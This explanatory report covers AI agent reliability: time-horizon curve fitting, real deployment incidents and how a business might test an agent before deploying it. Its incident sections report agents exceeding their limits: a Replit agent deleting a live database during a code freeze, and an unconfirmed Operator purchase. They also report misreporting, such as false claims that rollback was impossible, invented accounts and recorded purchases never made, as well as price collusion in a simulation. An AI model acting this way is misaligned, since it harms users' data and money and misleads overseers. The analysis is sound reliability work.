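METR tried several other curves, including one that allows for a 0.5% chance of failure on even the easiest task. The idea came from research on human reliability, which found that people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. This curve predicted held-out results about as well as the original curve. If agents do fail at least 0.5% of the time on every task, they have no 99.9% horizon, however long their 50% horizon becomes.

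### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simpler account of how success falls with task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Forethought's essay version of the paper compares it to radioactive decay, in which an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on its age.

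One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task consists of many steps, and failing at any of them can end the attempt. An agent with a 0.1% chance of failing at each step would complete 10 steps 99% of the time, 223 steps 80% of the time and 693 steps half the time.

Under a constant hazard, success halves with each further horizon length:

p = 0.5^(t / h)

An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete 50% of 27-hour tasks, 25% of 54-hour tasks and 12.5% of 81-hour tasks. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

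t = h × log p / log 0.5

Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, these are about 8.7 hours and 23 minutes. If the model were right, people who delegate short tasks would benefit greatly as horizons grow, because each doubling would halve the failure rate on those tasks.

### Evidence that the hazard falls

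Ord has since given up the constant hazard. In a January blog post, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to the formula:

p = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

The risk of failure stays constant throughout a task if k is 1, but if k is below 1, it is highest at the start and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted Hamilton's result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because every model's k was clearly below 1.

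Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Cognitive Dark Matter* from the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. A constant hazard implies a ratio of about 0.3, which is what they found for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The ratio was about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos and 0.04 for people. Individual models vary, and the March figures for Opus 4.6 give a ratio of 0.1.

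Between GPT-4 and Mythos, the 50% horizon grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 240, while the ratio stayed about the same. Models have therefore improved at short and long tasks together, which stretched the whole curve to the right. METR's own tests support this, since a version of its curve with the same steepness for all models best predicted held-out results.

Mineault and colleagues regard the fall from 0.3 to 0.2 as progress towards human performance. They suggest that people do well on long tasks because they notice their mistakes and change course, and that models are worse at this. For example, when they asked several models to build an app for practising chess endgames, the models mostly wrote competent software but filled it with impossible positions. The models had already loaded a chess library but didn't use it to check the positions.

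For short tasks, though, a low ratio is bad. Ord points out that if two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k does better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. A buyer who wants five-minute chores done should therefore prefer the agent with the higher ratio.

The hazard can also fall because some tasks are harder for an agent than others, even if the agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its hazard is constant on every task, but the harder tasks account for most of the early failures, so the overall curve drops quickly and then levels off. The 50% horizon would be 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon about 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. METR's data contain such differences. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always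 failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Extrapolating to 99%

With a ratio of 0.2, the Weibull formula gives a k of about 0.70. The 99% horizon is then 0.0145^(1/0.704), or 0.00245, of the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the different assumptions give these results:

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Failures in 1,000 five-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
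| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 2 |
| Logistic, ratio 0.2 | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 7 |
| Weibull, ratio 0.2 | 5.4 hours | 4 minutes | 12 |
| Weibull, human ratio of 0.04 | 1.1 hours | 0.6 seconds | 87 |

The last row absurdly implies that people who can do half of all 27-hour software jobs would fail more than 1% of one-second tasks. Part of the problem may lie in the human data, because METR's contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. When a contractor gives up on a short task, it makes people in general look unreliable at short tasks. But the main fault is in the method, which takes two points in the middle of a curve and assumes that the same formula holds for tasks hundreds or thousands of times shorter. The 4-minute estimate for AI agents relies on the same assumption, so it also deserves little trust.

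Even similar formulas can give different estimates of the 99% horizon. Ord reports that when each curve is fitted to the data, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does. The table shows only a twofold difference because both curves there have to pass through the same 50% and 80% points. Hamilton found that the two curves fit METR's results about equally well, and estimated that telling them apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Even if only Weibull curves are considered, Hamilton's range of k for leading models would put the 99% horizon anywhere from 1.4 to 15 minutes.

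The shape of the curve also determines how quickly failures on short tasks decline. Under a constant hazard, cutting their rate to a tenth requires a horizon ten times as long, which would take about a year at the current pace. Under the Weibull curve with a ratio of 0.2, it requires a horizon 26 times as long, which would take about 17 months at the same pace.

### Length is not difficulty

All these curves are based on the assumption that shorter tasks are easier for models, which is barely true of tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty depends on length. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's. It rose steadily over most of the range but was almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes. The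 estimates of 4, 8 and 23 minutes all fall within that flat stretch, where a task's length is a poor predictor of whether a model will fail it.

Repeated runs of the same tasks show that success depends heavily on something other than length. If length alone determined the chance of success and each run were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. On these tasks, models behave more like the imaginary agent A, which fails the same jobs every time, than like agent B. Trying a particular short task a few times is therefore likely to be more informative than estimating the success rate from the task's length.

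Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also make the 80% horizon hard to estimate. A reanalysis titled *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 15 minutes, while the reanalysis put it at less than one minute for a randomly chosen task. Thomas Kwa, lead author of the original METR paper, replied that METR's curve already includes the hard and easy tasks at each length. The critic accepted that point but stood by the estimate. A statistician who works with METR used a similar method and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The disagreement seems to come partly from how each statistical model treats tasks whose human completion times are only guesses.

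Most human times for the long tasks are estimates. In its January update of the task suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would turn a horizon of 27 hours into 12 or 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate of horizons is much better established than their length.

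### Work unlike METR's tasks

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of a particular workplace, and have answers that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models also did poorly on tasks that need judgement: they designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

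The difference is larger still for visual tasks. METR reported in January that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because of poor perception. If that ratio still held, a 27-hour software horizon at 50% success would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes of visual computer work at the same success rate. Models' vision has improved since then, so the ratio may have changed. METR also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

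*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The METR estimates are extrapolated from general capability scores, not measured, so the exact multiples are doubtful. Still, the finding that horizons were shorter in the companies' data is consistent with METR's finding that messy work is harder for agents.

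### Broken tasks and the 99% horizon

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, more than the 228 in its entire suite before the November update. If the tasks were too similar, they might not include the kind that an agent fails in ordinary use.

The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% of the short tasks have a wrong answer key or impossible instructions, a perfect agent scores 98%, and its 99% horizon is zero. METR's experience suggests that this is hard to achieve. In January it removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, nearly a third in total, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong, or an agent could pass by exploiting a loophole. The revised 50% horizons generally stayed within their earlier confidence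 intervals, which were wide, but an error rate of even a few percent would obscure a failure rate of one in 100.

METR expects the true 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have moved together so far. But this growth rate can't be used to predict when agents will be ready for a given job without a measured starting point. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 99% horizon of 23 minutes would reach an hour in about five months, while one of 4 minutes would take about 14. METR cautions that not every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon should be delegated to it, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

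## Agents in real jobs: a shop, a database and a purchase

Without a measured 99% horizon, a buyer might look at what agents have done in real jobs. Three cases from 2025 are well known: a shop that Anthropic's Claude ran at a loss, a live database that Replit's coding agent deleted, and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator made without the user's confirmation. They show how simple failures happen and how much the damage depends on what the surrounding software allows. A buyer can't tell from them how often agents fail, because the accounts leave out how many similar jobs went well.

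### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, the AI safety company that later set up the real shop with Anthropic.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices, and tells a helper agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or less if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each step is simple, so the test is mainly of whether the agent can keep going without losing track. The score is net worth, which includes unsold stock at its wholesale price:

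| | Runs | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $907 | $369 |
| One person | 1 | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | $335 | $266 |

Claude's average net worth was more than four times the starting money, but its net worth grew in only three of the five runs. Only one of the ten runs by Claude and o3-mini finished with more than $500 in cash. In its most successful run, Claude kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage.

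In its shortest run, the agent wrongly treated its orders as delivered and told the helper to stock goods that weren't there. It then concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and the point at which that memory filled up.

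### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Employees could message the agent on Slack to ask for products or complain. Andon's staff restocked the shelves and, without the agent knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

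The shop lost money, about $200 according to ITC.ua. Some of the mistakes would have been easy for most adults to avoid:

- A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. The agent said it would keep the request in mind. The sale would have brought in $85, more than two fifths of the month's loss.
- It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Buying these cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.
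- For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.
- It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. A discount of that size wipes out the profit on anything marked up by less than a third. When an employee pointed out the problem, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, then went back to offering them within days.

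In another episode, the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon employee, claimed it would deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer, and sent many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Anthropic blamed many of the failures on the harness, and suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too quick to grant requests. But the individual mistakes had different causes. The soft drink mistake was the model's own, because it had seen the offer and the arithmetic is trivial. The mistake with the cubes was partly due to missing information, because the inventory system didn't yet always show what the agent had paid for an item. Poor memory may explain why the discounts came back, but the agent could have written itself a note about the decision.

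### New models and stricter procedures

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It also added a customer database, a web browser, reminders, payment links and an inventory that always showed costs, according to its follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025). The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

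One of the most effective changes was a rule that the agent had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but both became realistic.

A second agent, which Anthropic appointed as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that the manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. One of the manager's messages also seems to contain a subtraction error. It gives a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should be $12,350.80.

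It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the stronger models. Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions over the same months, and its employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. The newer agents were still easy to mislead. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a security guard, at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum. When Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test the system, they talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, as Il Sole 24 Ore reports. (Both agents also approved a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids, but few adults would have known that either.)

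By June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs was describing the office vending machine as a solved problem. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says that it had become "a bit boring" within six months and that humans probably couldn't do much better. The same article describes a less successful trial, in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked another Andon agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before, though the goods arrived just in time. Petersson's explanation was that the agent does well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

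### Whether the simulation predicted the results

Claude failed to increase its net worth in two of its five simulated runs, so a single month of losses in the real shop is not very surprising, even though the average score alone would suggest a profit. The shop also used a different model, the successor to the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Backlund and Petersson had tested.

A bigger problem is that the simulated customers couldn't talk, so they couldn't ask for a discount, request a tungsten cube or claim to have been promised one for free. Each day's sales were calculated by a formula from the price, the day of the week, the month, the weather and the range of products, with some random variation. The simulation therefore couldn't reveal the weakness that cost the real shop so much.

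The 2025 simulation was a better guide to how agents get confused. The false belief about deliveries in it closely resembles the false purchase records in Fortune's trial more than a year later, and the email to the FBI resembles the emails to Anthropic's security team.

Andon has since made the simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon estimates that a good human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, and Epoch notes that even the top models make only a small fraction of that. This is hard to reconcile with Petersson's remark about humans, although an office fridge leaves less room for clever strategy than the simulation does.

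A high balance doesn't guarantee good conduct, either. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models had started by coordinating their prices, which could lead to legal action against the owner of a real business.

### The deleted database

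Replit's agent builds apps from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using it on an app with live data. The main events were these:

1. Lemkin declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing. It also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", as SFist (2025) reports.
2. The agent deleted the live database.
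3. When Lemkin asked why, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It rated the severity of the damage at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware.
4. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.
5. Lemkin found that the rollback worked after all, and said so in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

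The agent broke an explicit instruction and then gave false information about the damage. The second error could have been more harmful, because a user who believed the agent would have given up on data that was still recoverable. It is also a reason to doubt the agent's claim that it panicked, since a model produces such an explanation afterwards, in answer to a question, and not by consulting a record of what caused the action.

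Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. But according to an analysis by SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks, so it was poorly placed to advise anyone on recovery.

The main problem was the agent's permissions. Replit's blog, which PulseAugur reproduces, acknowledges that its apps had until then used one database for both development and live customer data. An agent experimenting with a draft could therefore destroy customer data, and the only safeguard was a written instruction not to do so.

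Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. Fortune (2025) lists the fixes: separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks, and a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. Replit now tells users that its database tool opens the live database as read-only.

A stronger model might well have respected the freeze. The Princeton team found that recent models broke fewer rules in its customer service tests, though they still broke some. Separate databases protect live data from mistakes in development with any model, but they would not have prevented the false statement about the rollback. To avoid that mistake, the agent needed to have the documentation or say that it didn't know.

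### The purchase without confirmation

Operator was an OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf. It bought something without first getting the user's required confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues cite it, alongside Replit, as an agent that internal assessments had judged capable and that then failed in use.

Their brief account doesn't explain how the safeguard worked, so it is unclear what went wrong. If the model had to recognise a purchase and stop to ask, a single lapse was enough to spend the user's money, though a stronger model would probably have lapsed less often. If the payment software was supposed to wait for the user's approval, the fault lay in that software, and a stronger model would have made little difference. Another possible cause is that the rule was no longer in the model's context when it reached the checkout. A backup would not have helped in any of these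 cases, because undoing a purchase depends on the seller.

Anthropic avoided the problem in the second phase of its shop by not giving the agent a way to pay. The agent could choose products and compare suppliers, but a person had to complete every purchase. This is slower, but it prevents this kind of failure however poor the model's judgement is, as long as the person reads the order before paying.

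Agents can also err by doing too little, as GPT-5.4 did on ClawBench when it never placed its food order. Training an agent to ask for confirmation more often may cause more of these failures.

### Eggs for a café without a stove

In 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona. According to Andon's own account of the first week of stocking up, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to use in fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its odder purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

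Mona may have ordered the eggs without knowing what equipment the kitchen had. A manager who has never seen the kitchen needs an equipment list, and it isn't clear from the quoted passage whether Mona had one. The canned tomatoes are harder to excuse, because it is common knowledge that they don't suit sandwiches. A stronger model would probably have got the tomatoes right, but without an equipment list it could still have ordered the eggs.

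Nobody had to approve the orders in advance, as far as the account shows, so the staff discovered the mistakes on delivery. Mona's reply about the oven shows that it could respond to a correction, but the correction came too late, after it had bought 120 eggs.

### Incidents without a count of uneventful runs

None of these accounts includes the number of comparable jobs that went well. The story of Replit's agent deleting a live database would read the same whether this happened once in 1,000 sessions or once in ten million. The first rate would make the agent far too dangerous to use on customer data, while at the second, most users would never encounter the problem.

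The incidents that become public are also unrepresentative. People share failures that are dramatic or funny, and a founder with a large following gets a faster response than a bookkeeper who finds a wrong date. Public accounts can also get the details wrong. The OECD incident database entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", even though the rollback had worked. California Insider likewise wrote that Lemkin had no way to undo the changes, repeating the agent's false statement after it had been corrected.

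Successful runs can contain simple failures that nobody reports. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, at a cost of about $1,000. Development cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also forgot where it had stored some login details, so a person had to step in, and it gave Apple's reviewers an invented phone number. The researchers found the invented number when they analysed the logs, and a company that counted only complaints would have missed it.

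Comparing incidents over time is no safer, because developers and customers give stronger models more work and more access. Anthropic's office agent had a fridge and no means of payment. A year later, the agent in charge of Andon's San Francisco boutique, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a company credit card, a phone and security cameras, according to AI Directory, and a budget of $100,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Invented figures show what this can do to the number of incidents:

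| | Older model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Failures | 100 | 200 |
| Share of jobs with access to money or live data | 5% | 20% |
| Failures with such access | 5 | 40 |

The stronger model fails a fifth as often but causes eight times as many serious incidents, assuming it is equally likely to fail on jobs with and without access. A newspaper reader would conclude that agents were getting worse, while a buyer who looked only at the failure rate would miss that the total damage had grown.

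Project Vend comes closest to providing a failure rate. Anthropic reports that the chief executive agent refused over 100 requests from the shopkeeper to go easy on customers and approved about eight times as many. That makes more than 900 decisions, about 89% of them in the customer's favor. This count shows that the chief executive was a weak check on the shopkeeper, which a single anecdote, such as the one about a free tungsten cube, could not establish. It still isn't a failure rate, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the approvals were justified.

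## Deciding whether an agent is safe to deploy

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle the 1,000 refund requests it gets each day, and the supplier points to the model's high scores in research mathematics and programming. The work is simple. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, and pays the right amount or refuses. The shop can't work out from the scores or from public incidents how often the agent would get this wrong. It has to decide how many mistakes it can accept, then find out whether the agent makes fewer.

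### The tolerable failure rate

The shop should set its limit on the failure rate before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever rate the agent achieves. Suppose a member of staff can check a refund for $2 and catches every error, and an uncaught error costs $500. If the agent fails at a rate f, leaving its work unchecked costs an average of 500f dollars per refund. This is less than the $2 cost of checking only if f is below 2/500, or 0.4%.

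| Failure rate | Errors in 1,000 refunds | Cost without checks | Cost of checking all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.4% | 4 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | $500 | $2,000 |

An agent that fails 2% of the time may still be worth using if someone checks its work. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds also has to count wrongly refused refunds as errors. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves the same request three times out of five and denies it twice, which could lead to complaints and legal trouble from the customers it turned down.

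Staff won't catch every error. If they catch only half, checking saves half as much and the break-even rate doubles to 0.8%. The checks are then worse value, but the agent is no safer. People who supervise a machine that is nearly always right also tend to stop paying attention. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, describes this problem in cars that steer themselves but need an alert driver. The shop could measure how many errors its staff catch by adding some deliberately wrong refunds to the ones they check.

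### Rare and irreversible harm

Average cost is a poor guide to safety when an agent could cause a disaster. Suppose the agent makes ordinary errors at a rate of 0.1%, and on each refund also has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something that costs $1 million, such as paying every customer on file. The average cost per refund is $0.50 for the ordinary errors plus $1 for the disaster, so leaving refunds unchecked is still cheaper on average than the $2 check. But the shop handles 365,000 refunds a year, which gives it a 31% chance of at least one disaster a year. If it has less than $1 million in reserve, it is running almost a one-in-three risk of bankruptcy each year to save 50 cents a refund. Some harms, such as leaking customers' bank details, can't be undone however much the shop spends.

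Even a score designed to measure safety can hide rare, serious violations. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the rate of rule violations by their average severity and subtract the result from 1. Serious violations count as 1 and minor ones as 0.25, so an agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, and the shop would do best to set a separate limit for each kind of severe harm.

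No practical trial could confirm a limit of one in a million, so the shop has to make the disaster impossible, or nearly so, by restricting what the agent can do. The shop's payment software can refuse any refund above a fixed amount, allow only one per order, pay only to the original card, and stop issuing refunds when the day's total gets too high.

### What a trial without failures can establish

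For ordinary errors, a trial can provide the answer. If the agent fails with probability f on each independent attempt, its chance of completing n attempts without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small f, ln(1 − f) is about −f. After n attempts with no failures, the upper bound on f is therefore about 3/n.

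| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.4% | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A test that allows no failures often rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.2%, half the shop's limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 748 attempts without a failure. A longer test that allows some failures rejects fewer good agents. Six or fewer failures in 3,000 attempts also rule out a rate of 0.4%, and the same agent would pass that test 61% of the time. The shop has to fix the number of attempts and the number of allowed failures in advance, because if it restarts the count after every failure, a bad agent will eventually pass by chance.

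The attempts also have to be independent. If the shop runs 300 requests ten times each and the agent always repeats its result, like the imaginary agent A, the shop learns no more than it would from running each request once. It would learn more from 3,000 different requests from the past year, including the returns after Christmas. Having staff check the results at $2 each would cost $6,000, as much as 12 uncaught errors.

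Past requests came from customers who were writing to people, and a bigger sample can't fix that weakness. Once some customers find a phrase that gets money out of the agent, they will use it again and tell others. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their reliability measures, and the 3/n rule doesn't cover them either.

### The benchmark score as a starting estimate

The benchmark score can still save the shop some work if it is used as a prior, meaning an estimate made before the trial. To get one, the shop needs records of earlier agents that had both benchmark scores and measured failure rates at similar work. Suppose those records show that agents with high scores failed 1% of refund requests on average, and agents with mediocre scores 4%. The shop can treat these figures as imaginary attempts, one failure in 100 or four in 100, and add the real ones:

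estimated failure rate = (imaginary failures + real failures) / (imaginary attempts + real attempts)

Statisticians call this updating a beta distribution. If the agent fails 0.2% of its real attempts, the estimates change as follows:

| Real attempts | Real failures | Estimate, high score | Estimate, mediocre score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00% | 4.00% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.33% | 0.83% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.27% | 0.55% |
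| 3,000 | 6 | 0.23% | 0.32% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.21% | 0.24% |

The high-scoring agent's estimate falls below the 0.4% limit after about 300 attempts, and the other agent's after about 1,800. Between those points, for example at 1,000 attempts, the decision still depends on the benchmark score. After about 1,800 attempts, both estimates are below the limit and the score no longer affects the decision. The high score therefore saves about 1,500 attempts, which would cost $3,000.

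The score stays useful through more testing if the shop wants to be confident that the failure rate is below some limit, rather than just have a best estimate of it. If each agent fails six times in 3,000 attempts, the chance that its true failure rate exceeds 0.4% is about 4% for the high-scoring agent and 21% for the other.

Counting the score as 100 attempts is a judgement. A larger number would be hard to justify, since no study appears to link general scores to failures at simple tasks across many current models. A larger number might not help the supplier either, because the high-scoring agent's starting estimate of 1% is above the limit. If the shop gave that estimate the weight of 1,000 attempts, the agent would need about 3,000 real ones to overcome it.

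### The precedent of self-driving cars

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars, whose failures are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock compared them with human drivers, who had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they were no worse, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove the cars safe before release, and called for other ways of testing and for rules that could change with the technology.

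Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars, expanded in stages. According to IIHS, it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started a limited service in Austin in 2024. In new cities, the cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel, then carry employees without one, and then carry the public.

Waymo's latest figures, from September 2026, cover 270 million driverless miles through June. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

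The distance is almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock asked for, but it included at least one death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot, was thrown in front of another vehicle and died. With one failure, the upper bound is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, so even if this was the only death, the bound would be about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Injury crashes are common enough to compare. Up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.71 per million miles, against 3.91 for human drivers.

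IIHS independently checked the record for 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. There were 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not do the same for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

Waymo's good average safety record did not rule out simple mistakes. In November 2026, California barred its cars from the state's freeways. Three had driven into closed construction zones, and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Within days, Waymo issued two software recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over places where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis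 from freeways*). Waymo's safety comparison covers ordinary streets but not freeways, where its cars have driven much less, so its low injury rate was not evidence about freeway driving.

### Assisting a person and acting alone

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent does alone, the more reliable it has to be. If a person approves each result, an inconsistent suggestion is only a nuisance, and they think this is why programmers adopted coding assistants so widely despite their faults. When an agent issues refunds by itself, nobody checks for mistakes before they affect the customer.

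They propose that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a closed pilot to real use, though they don't suggest numbers. They also warn that developers could score well without fixing the underlying faults, so passing should be required but not enough on its own. For the refund agent, a threshold for outcome consistency would add little, because an agent that fails less than 0.4% of the time can't score below 0.98. The threshold is more useful while the failure rate is still high, because staff can take over the requests that an agent like A always fails.

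The shop can move from one arrangement to the other in steps by raising the largest refund the agent may issue alone. If an error costs at most the amount of the refund, the limits are:

| Largest refund issued alone | Break-even failure rate | Attempts needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 4% | 74 |
| $500 | 0.4% | 748 |
| $5,000 | 0.04% | 7,488 |

Before the first step, staff approve every refund, and each approval also counts as a trial attempt. For some requests, staff should decide for themselves before seeing the agent's decision, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen.

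The cap has to be in the payment software, because a written instruction did not stop Replit's agent from deleting a database. Software limits can fail too. According to Understanding AI, a routing error in October 2025 sent a Waymo car that was not cleared for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right lane, and another driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A second, independent limit, such as a daily total, would protect the shop if the first one failed.

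European law also leaves developers to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article sets no maximum failure rate. The high-risk category includes systems for hiring and credit scoring, but not ordinary shop refunds. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so providers need to check which date is in force.

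### Monitoring and retesting

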